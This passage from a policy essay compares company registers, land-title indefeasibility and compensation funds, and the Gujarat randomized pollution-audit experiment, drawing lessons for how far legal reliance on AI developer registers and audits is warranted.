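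The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, or about one for every 160 verified appointments. Companies House also said that better detection had stopped more than 4,200 suspicious filings, including over 2,700 attempts to form a company.

These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure how many entries are false. Some corrections may only fix spelling mistakes. Someone who invented a director is unlikely to submit proof of identity for them, so the worst entries are probably among the 17% of appointments still unverified. Without a count of false entries from before the reform, it is hard to tell how much the problem has shrunk.

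An identity check also cannot establish who really controls a company, because a real person paid to pose as its owner would pass. New York's register of AI developers would have the same problem with hidden investors. Checks on the people who file documents for companies would close another gap, but Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan* (2026) reports that they have been delayed until at least November 2027.

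The fines so far have been very small. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026) reports that the first three convictions, in September, brought fines of £80, £166 and £307. One of the directors had verified his own identity but let an unverified colleague continue to act.

Most companies complied anyway, probably because a company cannot file its annual statement until all its directors are verified. Refusing an incomplete filing takes less effort than prosecuting the director afterwards, and an AI authority could also refuse incomplete filings. New York, for instance, could refuse to accept a disclosure statement until the developer supplies evidence of who owns the company.

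The law also protects outsiders when a director fails to comply. Mondaq's *Understanding ECCTA* explains that an unverified director commits an offence, but the appointment and anything the director does in the role remain valid. A supplier therefore keeps its contract even if the director who signed it had skipped the check. An AI law could similarly keep a hospital's contract valid even if the supplier's registration was defective.

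Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* (2026) also reports that Companies House plans to add public notes to entries where someone has missed the legal deadline for verification. AI registers could go further by marking each fact as declared by the developer or checked by an official. This would cost very little and stop customers from giving every line of an entry the same weight.

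### Why a buyer can trust the land register

Land registers give an entry much more legal force. Suppose a forger pretends to be Anna and sells her house to Ben, who suspects nothing and registers as the owner. Under a rule called *immediate indefeasibility*, Ben owns the house as soon as he registers, and Anna loses it. Under *deferred indefeasibility*, Anna can recover the house from Ben, but if he has already sold it to Carla, Carla keeps it because she bought it from the registered owner.

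Either way, Carla is protected, like a good-faith buyer in Germany. Mondaq's *Indefeasibility of title* describes Australia's older system, in which people had to prove ownership from the available evidence, so a buyer's lawyer had to research the land's history. Most Australian land now has Torrens title, under which a registered owner generally takes the land free of earlier unregistered claims. The University of Melbourne's *A Statutory Exception to Immediate Indefeasibility Explained* acknowledges that this can be unfair to people with earlier claims and describes a limited exception for fraud.

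The protection that keeps Carla safe also makes a forgery more valuable. Under the old system, the forger had to persuade Ben's lawyer that a series of earlier documents was sound, and Ben had good reason to check carefully because he could lose the house years later. With immediate protection, Ben has little reason to look beyond the register, so the forger has fewer people to deceive and can sell the house for its full price.

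The rule also determines who has a reason to check. *The Duel between Immediate and Deferred Indefeasibility* (1999) discusses a case from the Australian state of Victoria in which a swindler persuaded Mr and Mrs Taranto to hand over their certificate of title, promising to borrow against it and invest the money at 30%. The swindler and a solicitor forged the couple's signature on a mortgage and kept the loan. The lender, unaware of the forgery, registered the mortgage and later tried to enforce it.

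If the law protects such a lender immediately, the owners bear the loss from the lender's failure to check whether they had signed. Deferred protection would put the loss on the lender, which could more easily have checked. Australian courts have mostly preferred immediate protection. According to the law firm Maddocks, a later Victorian judgment held that a lender keeps a registered forged mortgage unless it took part in or knew about the fraud.

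New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland have since adopted a compromise under which a lender can lose its protection if it registers a forged mortgage without taking reasonable steps to verify the borrower's identity. Maddocks also describes a New South Wales case where the registered mortgage was genuine but someone had forged the instruction to pay out the loan. The court held that the mortgage secured nothing, so the lender could not collect any debt under it even though the entry was valid.

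An AI law could make protection conditional in the same way. A phone maker that looked up its supplier's model and checked the certificate would not be fined if the entry turned out to be false, unless it had ignored an obvious mismatch. Lawmakers would have to define what counts as a reasonable check.

### How compensation funds share the loss

A land register that can deprive an owner of their house needs some way to compensate them. Cooper's *The Versatility of State Indemnity Provisions* gives the usual moral argument that the state should pay because its registration system created the risk. In England and Wales, a state guarantee covers people for losses caused by a mistake in the register, including a forged transfer.

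Fraud cost HM Land Registry little in the year to March 2025. Officials identified 86 fraudulent applications among 4,429,092, or about one in 51,500, according to the registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025). They made four payments for fraud and forgery, totalling £398,964.

Claims cost more the next year, when HM Land Registry (2026) paid £932,886, including legal costs, on five claims for fraud and forgery. The largest payment was £580,183 for one forged transfer. The five claims cost about 20 pence per application, based on that year's 4.6 million applications. Officials recovered only £112,192 from other parties towards claims of every kind, so the state bore nearly all the cost.

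The count of 86 includes only the frauds that officials identified, and some owners may not yet know that they have lost their homes. Nine new fraud claims worth £6 million arrived in the year to March 2026, so the cost could rise. Even so, the payments are very small for a system that lets a stranger buy a house relying largely on an official record.

Checks before registration and owners who watch their own entries probably explain much of this. More than 900,000 accounts receive alerts when someone applies to change a property's record. In one case, owners received an alert about a £360,000 bungalow, went to see it, and found new locks and a "For Sale" sign. They contacted the registry, which cancelled the transfer.

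The comparison with AI is poor here because Anna knows whether she has sold her house, whereas no customer knows whether a developer has understated its training computation or the risks it found. The closest equivalent to Anna is an employee who knows the true figure and who may have to risk their job to report it.

A compensation fund would also be harder to set up. If one false safety entry cost customers $50 million and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $5 million rather than 20 pence. The nine honest developers, paying for a competitor's lie, would have a reason to want better checks, but they might prefer a register that nobody could legally rely on.

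### Who pays the pollution auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced annual audits of heavily polluting factories. Auditors visit a plant in three seasons, measure its pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The penalties were severe on paper. The regulator could close a plant that did not submit an audit and have its water and electricity disconnected. It could also strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

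However, plants chose and paid their own auditors, as AI developers in Illinois will from 2028. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore could not have taken all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, put a randomly chosen 233 under new rules, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

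- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee, initially 45,000 rupees, from a central fund.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

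Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, so they could check both groups' reports against independent measurements.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings for airborne particles between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

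Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. The auditors had apparently invented figures just below the limit, which look more believable than very low ones. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot fully explain the result.

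Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, readings at plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at plants under the old rules. The drop was mainly in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

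The proportion of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, which Duflo and colleagues relate to how the regulator used penalties. The plants that cleaned up were those that risked the harshest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to disconnect a plant's utilities, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

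The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. But random assignment would do little good if a plant could still bribe its auditor with little risk of a repeat visit, and repeat visits might do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find work.

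The new rules also did not clearly increase reporting. In the first year, 30% of plants under the new rules submitted no audit, compared with 26% under the old ones. In the second year the figures were 30% and 36%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Some of these plants had closed or claimed to be exempt, but Duflo and colleagues think especially dirty plants may have avoided submitting audits. An AI authority that improves its audits will still need another way to find developers who never file.

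AI auditors face very similar incentives, but their work is harder to repeat. A pollution inspector can return to the same chimney ten days later, but an AI auditor can repeat part of a training run only if the developer saved checkpoints. It would be easier to recheck whether two employees approved each transfer of weights, because a second auditor could read the same logs.

AI also has far fewer auditors and companies to audit. Gujarat had 34 audit firms in the experiment's second year, but only a handful of organisations may be qualified to audit a frontier developer. Each would need months to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex settings like this. A state could collect the fees itself, assign each developer an auditor for three years, and have another team repeat a fifth of the checks.

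A tentative estimate puts the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. Auditing an AI developer would cost far more, but the fees would still be small compared with a $167 million training run.

### When legal effect helps and when it invites fraud

Supporters of legal effect argue that people take more care over a record when something depends on it. The UK's identity checks give this some support, since companies that needed to file their annual statements got their directors verified. Gujarat is a strong counterexample. Auditors there wrote false reports even though the law allowed the regulator to end their business. In the heart trials, reporting seems to have improved before anyone could impose a fine. Penalties evidently do little unless somebody is likely to detect false reporting.

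Legal effect does raise the reward for a single forgery. One forged transfer cost the English land register more than half a million pounds. But reward isn't all that matters, because published figures suggest that fraud is less common in land registers than in the company register, where a false entry is usually worth much less. Both sets of figures include only what officials found. The difference is probably that a forger had to get past checks to take a house, while almost anyone could enter a false address for a company.

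The table sets out the conditions that seem to decide between the two claims.

| Record | Check at entry | Who pays the checker | Who bears the loss from a false entry | What outsiders can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Researchers declare their own plan | Often nobody, because readers do the checking | Patients and doctors | The published article |
| UK companies since 2025 | Identity, but not real control | The state, or the person using a private agent | Usually whoever trusted the company | Other records of the same people |
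| Land in England and Wales | Officials examine the documents | Applicants, through fees to the state | Mostly the state | What the real owner knows |
| Gujarat pollution, old rules | The auditor's readings | The plant | People exposed to the pollution | Very little |
| Gujarat pollution, new rules | The auditor's readings, with a fifth repeated | A central fund | People exposed to the pollution, but auditors also lose pay | The repeat readings |

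Checking an entry before it is registered matters most when the entry takes effect immediately, as in a land register, because a later correction may come after the money is gone. It matters less in a trial register, where an entry brings researchers little benefit until they publish and readers can compare the paper with the entry. The value of a check also depends on who pays the checker. The old Gujarat system had plenty of auditors, but the plants they audited paid them, and their reports made false pollution readings look official.

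It also helps to put the loss on the person best able to check, as the Australian rule for careless lenders does. The people harmed by pollution could not measure a factory's emissions, and an AI company's customers are in much the same position. Making customers bear the loss would not produce more checking, so it would make more sense to put it on the developer, and on an auditor who approved a false record without checking it.

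Legally protecting people who rely on an AI register therefore looks safe for a few facts that officials can confirm, such as a developer's legal identity, the date of a filing and the hash of a file lodged on that date. Protecting reliance on the stated size of a training run would be premature until an independent party regularly re-runs part of the work. Protecting reliance on a developer's own safety tests would be even worse, because a developer that paid its own auditor could then get the kind of official backing for its claims that made a forged transfer worth £580,183.
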